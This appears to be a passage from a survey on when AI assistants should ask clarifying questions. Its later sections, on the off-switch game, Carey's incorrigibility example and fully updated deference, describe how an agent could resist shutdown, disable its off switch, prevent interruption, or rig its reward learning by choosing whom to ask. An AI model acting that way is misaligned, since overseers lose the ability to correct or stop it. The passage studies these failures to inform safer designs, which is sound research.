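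Results varied widely between models. On shopping tasks, the method judged 72% of requests correctly with GLM-4.7 and 44% with GPT-5.1. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 rarely asked unnecessary questions (its precision was 0.94), but it missed about half of the incomplete requests. Matsnev found that the best threshold varied between models and tasks.

The extra reporting may also interfere with the work. Across all five benchmarks, the average success rate was 28.6% with a single confidence figure, 27.8% when the assistant remembered earlier figures, and 27.0% with the two-number method. These differences are small, and each combination of method and benchmark covered only 100 tasks. Matsnev found that in failed attempts, the assistant often spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on the action. Overconfidence is a clearer problem, as GPT-5.1's stated confidence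 was higher than its actual success rate with every method and on every benchmark.

### Choosing the moment to interrupt

The burden of a question also depends on when it is asked, but the methods above treat all questions as equally burdensome or measure the burden by word count. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a kitchen robot whose penalty for interrupting is highest just after it asks a question and then falls steadily to a minimum.

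The robot, which uses a method called BALI, hears a vague preference such as "I want a quick Italian dinner" and watches what the person does. A language model suggests dishes that would fit both and assigns a probability to each. If n dishes are still plausible, the robot asks a question when

H(b) > C(t) log n,

where H(b) is the entropy of its belief and C(t) is the current penalty for interrupting. Since log n is the highest possible entropy for n dishes, the rule compares the penalty with uncertainty as a fraction of its maximum.

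Suppose C falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over the six steps after a question, and the robot gives one dish a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each. Its uncertainty is 68% of the maximum, or 0.68. After two steps C is 0.7, which is still above 0.68, so the robot stays quiet. After three steps C is 0.6, and the robot asks unless the person's actions have already made the answer clear. The delay gives the robot a chance to learn the answer without asking.

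The robot then picks the question with the greatest expected information gain. The rule for when to ask depends on total uncertainty and not on any particular question, although Ghose and colleagues describe their robot as weighing information gain against the penalty. The robot can therefore interrupt even if none of its questions would help much. It also doesn't consider whether the remaining dishes call for different next steps.

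In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot asked an average of 1.94 questions while preparing recipes that took about 23 steps. Without questions, its best guess about the dish was right 57.5% of the time, and it took 4.9 unnecessary steps per session. With questions, these figures improved to 75.2% and 4.1 with a small language model, and to 78.9% and 3.1 with a larger one. Asking helped in the simulation, but no version of the robot had a constant penalty, so the results don't show how much the timing of the questions contributed.

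Ghose and colleagues also ran three sessions with people from their research group who hadn't worked on the project. In one, a participant wanted "something healthy" and began fetching vegetables. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl. When the participant said "The bowl", it helped make a salad, although the participant marked one of its actions as a mistake. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds per step. The three sessions show that the system can run on a real robot, but they are too few to measure whether people find its questions well timed.

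### How often deployed assistants ask

Developers can observe real users on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and AI agents, including the company's coding assistant, Claude Code. Two summaries of the research give different but compatible comparisons of how often Claude Code stops to ask. *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, by the software vendor Darwin, reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes, reports that on complex tasks Claude Code asks more than twice as often as people interrupt it.

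Darwin also lists the most common reasons for stopping. Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, asked for diagnostic information in 21%, and asked about a vague request in only 13%. Benchmarks that remove details from a request therefore cover a small part of what this assistant asks about. A choice between approaches often comes up only after the assistant has done some of the work and found two ways to continue. REVOIR can't yet ask questions at that point in a task.

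People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). In some of these cases, the assistant may have needed to ask for the context first. In others, neither side may have known it would matter until the work was under way, so the figure doesn't measure how often the assistant failed to ask when it should have.

A value-of-information rule would tend to produce this higher rate of questions on hard tasks if those tasks involve more uncertainty and more serious mistakes. But Darwin reports that Anthropic trains Claude to recognise its own uncertainty and ask for help, which is closer to fine-tuning than to REVOIR's explicit calculation. The higher rate also doesn't conflict with the finding that reasoning models asked less at higher effort, because that experiment varied how long a model reasoned about the same questions, not their difficulty.

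Counting an assistant's questions doesn't measure whether the answers were worth the interruption. To measure that, a developer could have the assistant skip a random sample of the questions it was about to ask, on tasks where mistakes are easy to undo. The developer could then compare the finished work and the users' time with those from conversations in which the assistant asked.

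## When the assistant's model of its user is wrong

The assistant uses its own belief and user model to estimate what an answer is worth. If either is wrong, it can become nearly certain of the wrong goal and then see no reason to ask more questions.

### Trusting the answers too much

Suppose the travel assistant can ask "Oregon or Maine?" as often as it likes. It hears correctly 85% of the time but assumes it does so 99% of the time. Starting from 0.70, hearing "Oregon" raises its belief in Oregon to 0.996, and hearing "Maine" lowers it to 0.023. Either way, it is so sure of one city that even a perfect answer would not be worth losing another point. It therefore asks once and books whatever it hears.

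| Accuracy the assistant assumes | When it books | Reward it expects | Reward it actually averages | Wrong tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | After one reply | 8.70 | 4.50 | 15% |
| 85% (correct) | Two more replies of "Oregon" than "Maine", or three more of "Maine" | 6.42 | 6.42 | 1.3% |
| 65% | One more reply of "Oregon", or three more of "Maine" | 1.27 | 6.36 | 5.6% |

Overestimating the accuracy of the answers loses 1.92 points, while underestimating it at 65% loses only 0.06. But a larger underestimate can do more harm, because an assistant that assumed 50% would consider every answer useless, book Oregon immediately and earn 1 point.

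Asking the same question twice would often expose the overconfident assistant's error. Two replies about the same trip disagree 25.5% of the time if the assistant hears correctly 85% of the time, but only 2% of the time if it hears correctly 99% of the time. This assistant never asks twice, so it never sees a disagreement. It could discover the problem only through complaints about wrong tickets, or if a designer made it repeat some questions as a test.

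The damage depends on which mistake the assistant makes, so it helps to define robustness for a particular pair of models. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) does this for machines that infer rewards from behaviour. Roughly, an assumed model of behaviour is robust to a different, true model if the inferred reward function is within a distance ε of the correct one.

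Tests of assistants can miss such errors if the simulated user follows the same model that the assistant assumes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided this by giving REVOIR an internal user model that differed from the simulator used to test it. Both were language models, however, so they may have mispredicted people's replies in some of the same ways.

### Goals the assistant has ruled out

Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each goal by a likelihood, so a goal that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the user says. Suppose the designer of a ticket-booking assistant listed only Portland, Oregon, and Portland, Maine, as possible goals, but the user wants Portland, Texas. The user answers "neither" to each question, but the speech recogniser turns every reply into "Oregon" or "Maine" at random. If the assistant assumes the recogniser is 85% accurate, it will ask six questions on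 average, become 98.7% sure of one of the two cities, and book the wrong ticket every time.

The designer could add "somewhere else" to the list with a probability of 1%, and let the recogniser report "neither". If the recogniser reports "neither" for 90% of users going elsewhere and 1% of the others, a single such report raises the probability of "somewhere else" from 1% to 48%. The assistant then has a good reason to ask where the user wants to go, though it still can't book the right ticket until it works out the destination.

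A less obvious version of this problem occurs when the user's true goal is on the assistant's list but the user model rules out something the user does. A robot that assumes users never make mistakes will permanently eliminate the true goal after one slip of the joystick. The inference ceiling in the block-building game is a milder problem because the evidence there is too weak to overcome the prior but never eliminates the true goal.

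### The off switch as a source of information

Users can also correct an assistant by stopping it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It doesn't know U but has a belief about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

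A rational human allows the action only if U is at least 0. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its better alternative, is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the robot's belief. This is the value of a perfect answer to the question "Should I do this?", so it can't be negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reasoning as exactly analogous to the theorem that information has non-negative expected value.

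Suppose the travel assistant, still 70% sure of Oregon, is about to book that ticket, and the user can stop it. Booking immediately is worth 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant waits for the user's decision, the user allows the booking in the 70% of cases where it is worth 10 and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth 7. The assistant lets the user stop it because the user's choice carries information about θ. It would gain nothing by waiting for a power cut that stopped it at random.

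Real users make mistakes. If the user chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than booking when e is below 46%. But for an assistant that is 99% sure of Oregon, booking is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it books without waiting if the user makes mistakes more than about 2% of the time. If the assistant is completely certain that the action is good, any chance that the user will mistakenly shut it down is enough to make it act without waiting.

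Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general trade-off for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the human allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes, then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choice tracks U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it equally often but at random. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

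*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for several models of imperfect users. If the user is not fully rational, a robot that is certain of the user's preferences will disable its off switch.

This result depends on the assistant having the right amount of uncertainty. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure of Oregon when the evidence supports only 70%, and the user makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. It values waiting at 9.40 and booking at 9.70, so it books without letting the user intervene. With the correct belief, it would value waiting at 6.35 and booking at 1, so it would wait.

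A designer can't solve this simply by making the robot very uncertain. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, because it became worse at judging which action to propose. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### A robot with a programming error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the robot's reward function contains a mistake. In its example, a safe action earns 1 point. A risky action earns 2 points if θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1, and the two values are equally likely. But in 10% of games, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot believes that the risky action earns 54 points when θ is 1.

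The faulty robot takes the risky action no matter what the human recommends. In 5% of games this loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other games can add at most 1.9 to it, so the human can't achieve a positive average.

Letting the human order a shutdown before the harm occurs doesn't help. The robot treats the order as evidence about θ, but it expects to gain from continuing whether θ is 0 or 1, so the order has no value as information. More orders won't help either, because the true reward function is not among the possibilities the robot considers.

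If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This earns 1 point when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot's planning takes the hard-coding into account, so it will, if possible, avoid any situation in which the human can give the order.

Carey also considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even a working robot shut down, so it does nothing useful. A reward equal to what the robot expected to gain by continuing removes its reason to resist the order, but then even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else, is enough to make it resist.

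One reply is to give the robot a prior broad enough to include such an error. Suppose the faulty robot gave the correct reward function a 10% probability, and so put the chance of disaster from the risky action at 5%. If humans order a shutdown in 99.5% of disastrous cases and 0.5% of other cases, a shutdown order raises the chance of disaster to 91%, and the robot would then stop. This reply works for any error that the robot's prior includes.

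Carey considers it unrealistic for a robot to reason over every possible world and reward function, because that would take far too much computation. Designers will use approximations instead, and those can contain errors too. He prefers a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, so that it still works when other parts of the robot don't. The module also has to leave the robot with no reason to remove it, which his examples show is difficult. His criticism is strongest for a shutdown mechanism meant as a last resort, because people need it most when their other assumptions have failed.

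Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed another safeguard in 2017, in which the robot follows orders for a while and checks whether its model predicts them. If the model predicts badly, the robot keeps following orders. This would catch many mistakes, but Carey gives a counterexample in which the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one. A travel assistant would have a similar problem if it recorded both cities as "Portland". It would predict perfectly that the user wants a ticket to Portland and pass the check, but it might then always book a ticket to the wrong city.

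*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also rejects relying on a single reward function. It presents a proof that no such function can satisfy five standard criteria for accepting correction across a class of POMDPs in which the agent can shut down or tamper with its reward. It instead proposes separate objectives ranked by priority, with safety ahead of the task.

### When there is nothing left to learn

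In the off-switch game, the human's choice is the robot's only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and decide for itself. This possibility is central to the "problem of fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the problem as a challenge from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's centre at Berkeley.

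The argument in *updated deference*, an article on the problem, runs as follows:

1. An uncertain AI defers to people because their choices are evidence about its true goal.
2. It would do better still by observing people until it has learned all it can about that goal, and then pursuing the goal itself.
3. After that, people's choices tell it nothing new, so it has no further reason to defer.
4. An AI that foresees this may resist being shut down now, so that it can finish learning and act later.

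For example, suppose the travel assistant can read the user's email, which identifies the right city 99% of the time. If the email indicates Oregon, the assistant becomes 99.6% sure, and booking is worth 9.87. Letting the user decide whether to stop the booking would be worth only 9.45 if the user makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. The assistant therefore books without asking. It also has a reason to prevent the user from interrupting it before it has read the email.

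If the user never made mistakes and could decide instantly, letting them check the assistant's decisions would never lower the expected reward, even after the assistant had fully learned their goal. But the benefit of checking shrinks to zero as the assistant becomes certain, so a small chance of user error or a short delay is enough to outweigh that benefit.

One could reply that a well-informed assistant has less need to defer. If its belief is correct, the user in this example does better when the assistant books the ticket. *updated deference* largely concedes this point. If people knew how to write a prior that would reliably lead an AI to their true values, they could let it learn and act, and most of the need for correction would disappear. The objection is that nobody knows how to write such a prior. An AI with a flawed prior could learn everything its prior allows and still be wrong,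 and it would resist people's attempts to replace the prior.

The article also discusses making the AI believe that it can't learn its goal from people's behaviour. But then it has less reason to think that people will pursue that goal well after shutting it down. If no observation can reduce its uncertainty, it maximises the average reward over the goals it considers possible, and so behaves as if it had a fixed goal. The article argues instead for an AI that treats a shutdown order as evidence that its reasoning will go wrong even after it takes the order into account, but offers no working design for one.

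In both Carey's example and this argument, deference based on uncertainty protects people from errors that the assistant considers possible, and the hard cases are the errors it doesn't consider. A broader prior leaves fewer of these errors, but the assistant can't tell from its own confidence whether any remain.

### Steering its own evidence

An assistant might also try to influence what it learns, for example by asking a leading question. If it updates its belief correctly, it can't expect this to work. For each possible reply o to an action a, Bayes' rule gives

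P(o | b, a) · b_o(θ) = P(o | θ, a) · b(θ).

Summing both sides over all replies gives the average future belief on the left and b(θ) on the right, because the probabilities P(o | θ, a) sum to 1. Since b(θ) does not depend on the action a, no choice of question can change the average.

Suppose the assistant asks, "You mean Oregon, right?" Users who want Oregon say yes 95% of the time, and those who want Maine say yes 60% of the time, because they are in a hurry or misread the question. If the assistant's model includes these rates, a yes raises its belief in Oregon only from 0.70 to 0.79, and a no lowers it to 0.23. Averaged over the replies users give, its belief stays at 0.70. But if the assistant treats a yes like an ordinary reply of "Oregon" that is right 85% of the time, and a no like a reply of "Maine", its belief becomes 0.93 after a yes or 0.29 after a no, and the average rises to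 0.83.

If the assistant uses the same wrong model to predict replies, it won't expect this shift. An assistant that predicts replies accurately but interprets them by a fixed, faulty rule is more dangerous, because it can work out which question will produce the answer it prefers.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this danger using the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child adopts whichever goal the parent names. Achieving that goal earns 10 points if it is to become a banker and 1 point if it is to become a doctor.

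A child might choose a career by asking one parent what to do. If the parents agree but the child doesn't know what they think, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process "uninfluenceable", and correct Bayesian learning about a fixed θ is an example. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the goal. They call this kind of process "riggable", because the agent's actions can change which goal it learns on average.

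A process can also be unriggable but still open to influence. In another of their examples, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black in chess, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals "white wins" and "black wins" without changing which colour it will play. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the average doesn't change. But whichever way the coin lands, the swap changes the agent's goal from winning to losing, which is much easier, so the agent makes the swap.

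They tested the career example in a small grid world where an agent lost 0.1 points for each move. The standard agent adopted the goal named by the first parent it asked, or weighted the two goals equally if it asked neither. A second agent assumed the right goal was whichever one the mother would name if asked. Both agents' scores in the table are based on the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Second agent's reward |
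|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (the agents know this) | Goes to hear the mother's answer, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (the agents know this) | Asks neither and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the standard agent avoids a question because it knows the answer. Hearing "doctor" would change the goal the agent uses to score itself and lower its expected reward. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that the answer reveals the goal without changing it.

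A riggable process can even make an agent choose an option that is worse than another for every goal. Suppose asking the mother loses 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because the 10 − 1 = 9 points it gets by asking her are more than the 1 point available as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process has this flaw after some reassignment of its reward functions.

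Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what would have happened under a fixed policy, as the second agent illustrates. An AI told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that person would have written had the AI never been switched on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. This solution requires a precise definition of the hypothetical case and a way to estimate what would have happened in it. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable.

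An uninfluenceable process protects only the assistant's learning. The assistant can still affect what the user sees, for example by hiding options, and what the user comes to like.

### Users who are still learning what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption, used so far, that the user knows θ. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. In each round, the user suggests a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and the user sees the payout. The robot sees the suggestions but not the payouts. The machines could represent ways of arranging a desk that the user has to try before knowing which they prefer.

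If the user already knows the best machine and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can play the most frequent suggestion and make only a limited number of mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. With a user who is still learning, the same rule can fail permanently. Suppose the best machine pays nothing the first few times and the user switches to a mediocre one. The robot takes the repeated suggestions of the second machine as evidence that it is best and keeps playing it, so the user never gets the experience that would correct the mistake.

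A robot that knows the user is learning can occasionally try every machine, so that the user sees more payouts. Chan and colleagues prove that if the robot does this trying less and less often, and otherwise plays the user's most frequent suggestion, its average loss per round approaches zero. The proof requires that the user suggest the machine with the best record to date more often than any other machine.

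A user who learns badly alone can still be easy to help. Suppose the user stays with a machine after it pays and switches at random after it doesn't. Alone, this user never stops switching away from the best machine. But when payouts are either 0 or 1, the robot can infer from each suggestion whether the last play paid, so an ideal robot can do as well as if it saw the payouts itself. In simulation, the user and robot together fell 3.5 points short of always playing the best machine, close to the best unassisted learner's shortfall of 3.2.

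Robots were trained for several kinds of simulated user, with four machines and 50 rounds. The table gives the change in total reward compared with the user playing alone.

| How the simulated user learns | Robot with the correct user model | Robot that assumes the user already knows the best machine |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a payout, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
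| Picks each machine in proportion to the chance that it is best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours machines that might turn out well (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that made the wrong assumption was worse than no help for four of the five users. Even the correct model slightly harmed the near-optimal learner, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. For three of the five users, a robot that made the wrong assumption estimated the payout rates less accurately after five suggestions than before it saw any.

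A robot that accounts for its user's learning can still fail to help if it assumes the wrong kind of learning. Only the correct model helped the user in the first row. However, the robot trained for that user also helped the next three, so a designer may not need an exact model of every user. The users' strategies were all simple and simulated, and the results don't show which of them, if any, resembles how people discover what they like.

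### Preferences that change

In the bandit, the payout rates stay fixed while the user learns about them. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published results for repeated assistance games in which the user's preference can change every round. Only the user sees the preference, but the user and the assistant both see the reward, which makes the assistant's task easier than in the bandit.

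They compare the pair's total reward with 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies could have earned in hindsight. Their algorithms for the user and the assistant fall short of this benchmark by an amount that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. If the two agree on a code before they start, the total shortfall grows roughly as √T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring these factors and constants, multiplying the number of rounds by 10,000 divides the average shortfall by 10 without a code and by 100 with one.

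No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63% with a similarly vanishing shortfall unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses games in which the user has fewer signals than preferences, so the pair must choose which preferences to serve well. Finding the best choice is then as hard as the maximum coverage problem, in which the goal is to cover as many items as possible with a limited number of sets.

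These guarantees hold only if the sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. The preferences can change in any way from round to round, but not in response to what the user or assistant does. The guarantees fail if they can. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the user has two signals, and the pair earns 1 point when the assistant identifies the current preference. In hindsight, some fixed code would have worked in at least two-thirds of the rounds. But an adversary who knows the pair's past choices can always pick a preference that the pair has at most an even chance of communicating. The pair then scores at least one-sixth of a point less per round than that code would have, however long they play.

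The user and assistant can't prevent this by randomising, because they choose their policies independently and can't coordinate their random choices. An adversary can exploit that. The result means that these guarantees don't cover preferences that the assistant helps to shape, such as a taste in food that gradually changes in response to its suggestions. But an ordinary person whose tastes change this way isn't trying to make the assistant fail, so it may still be able to help them.

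The theorem also assumes that the user follows a particular learning algorithm. That algorithm tracks past preferences, calculates a policy for both players, and changes that policy only occasionally so that the assistant can keep up. Real users won't do this unless it resembles what they already do, so a designer who relies on the guarantee is again relying on a model of the user.
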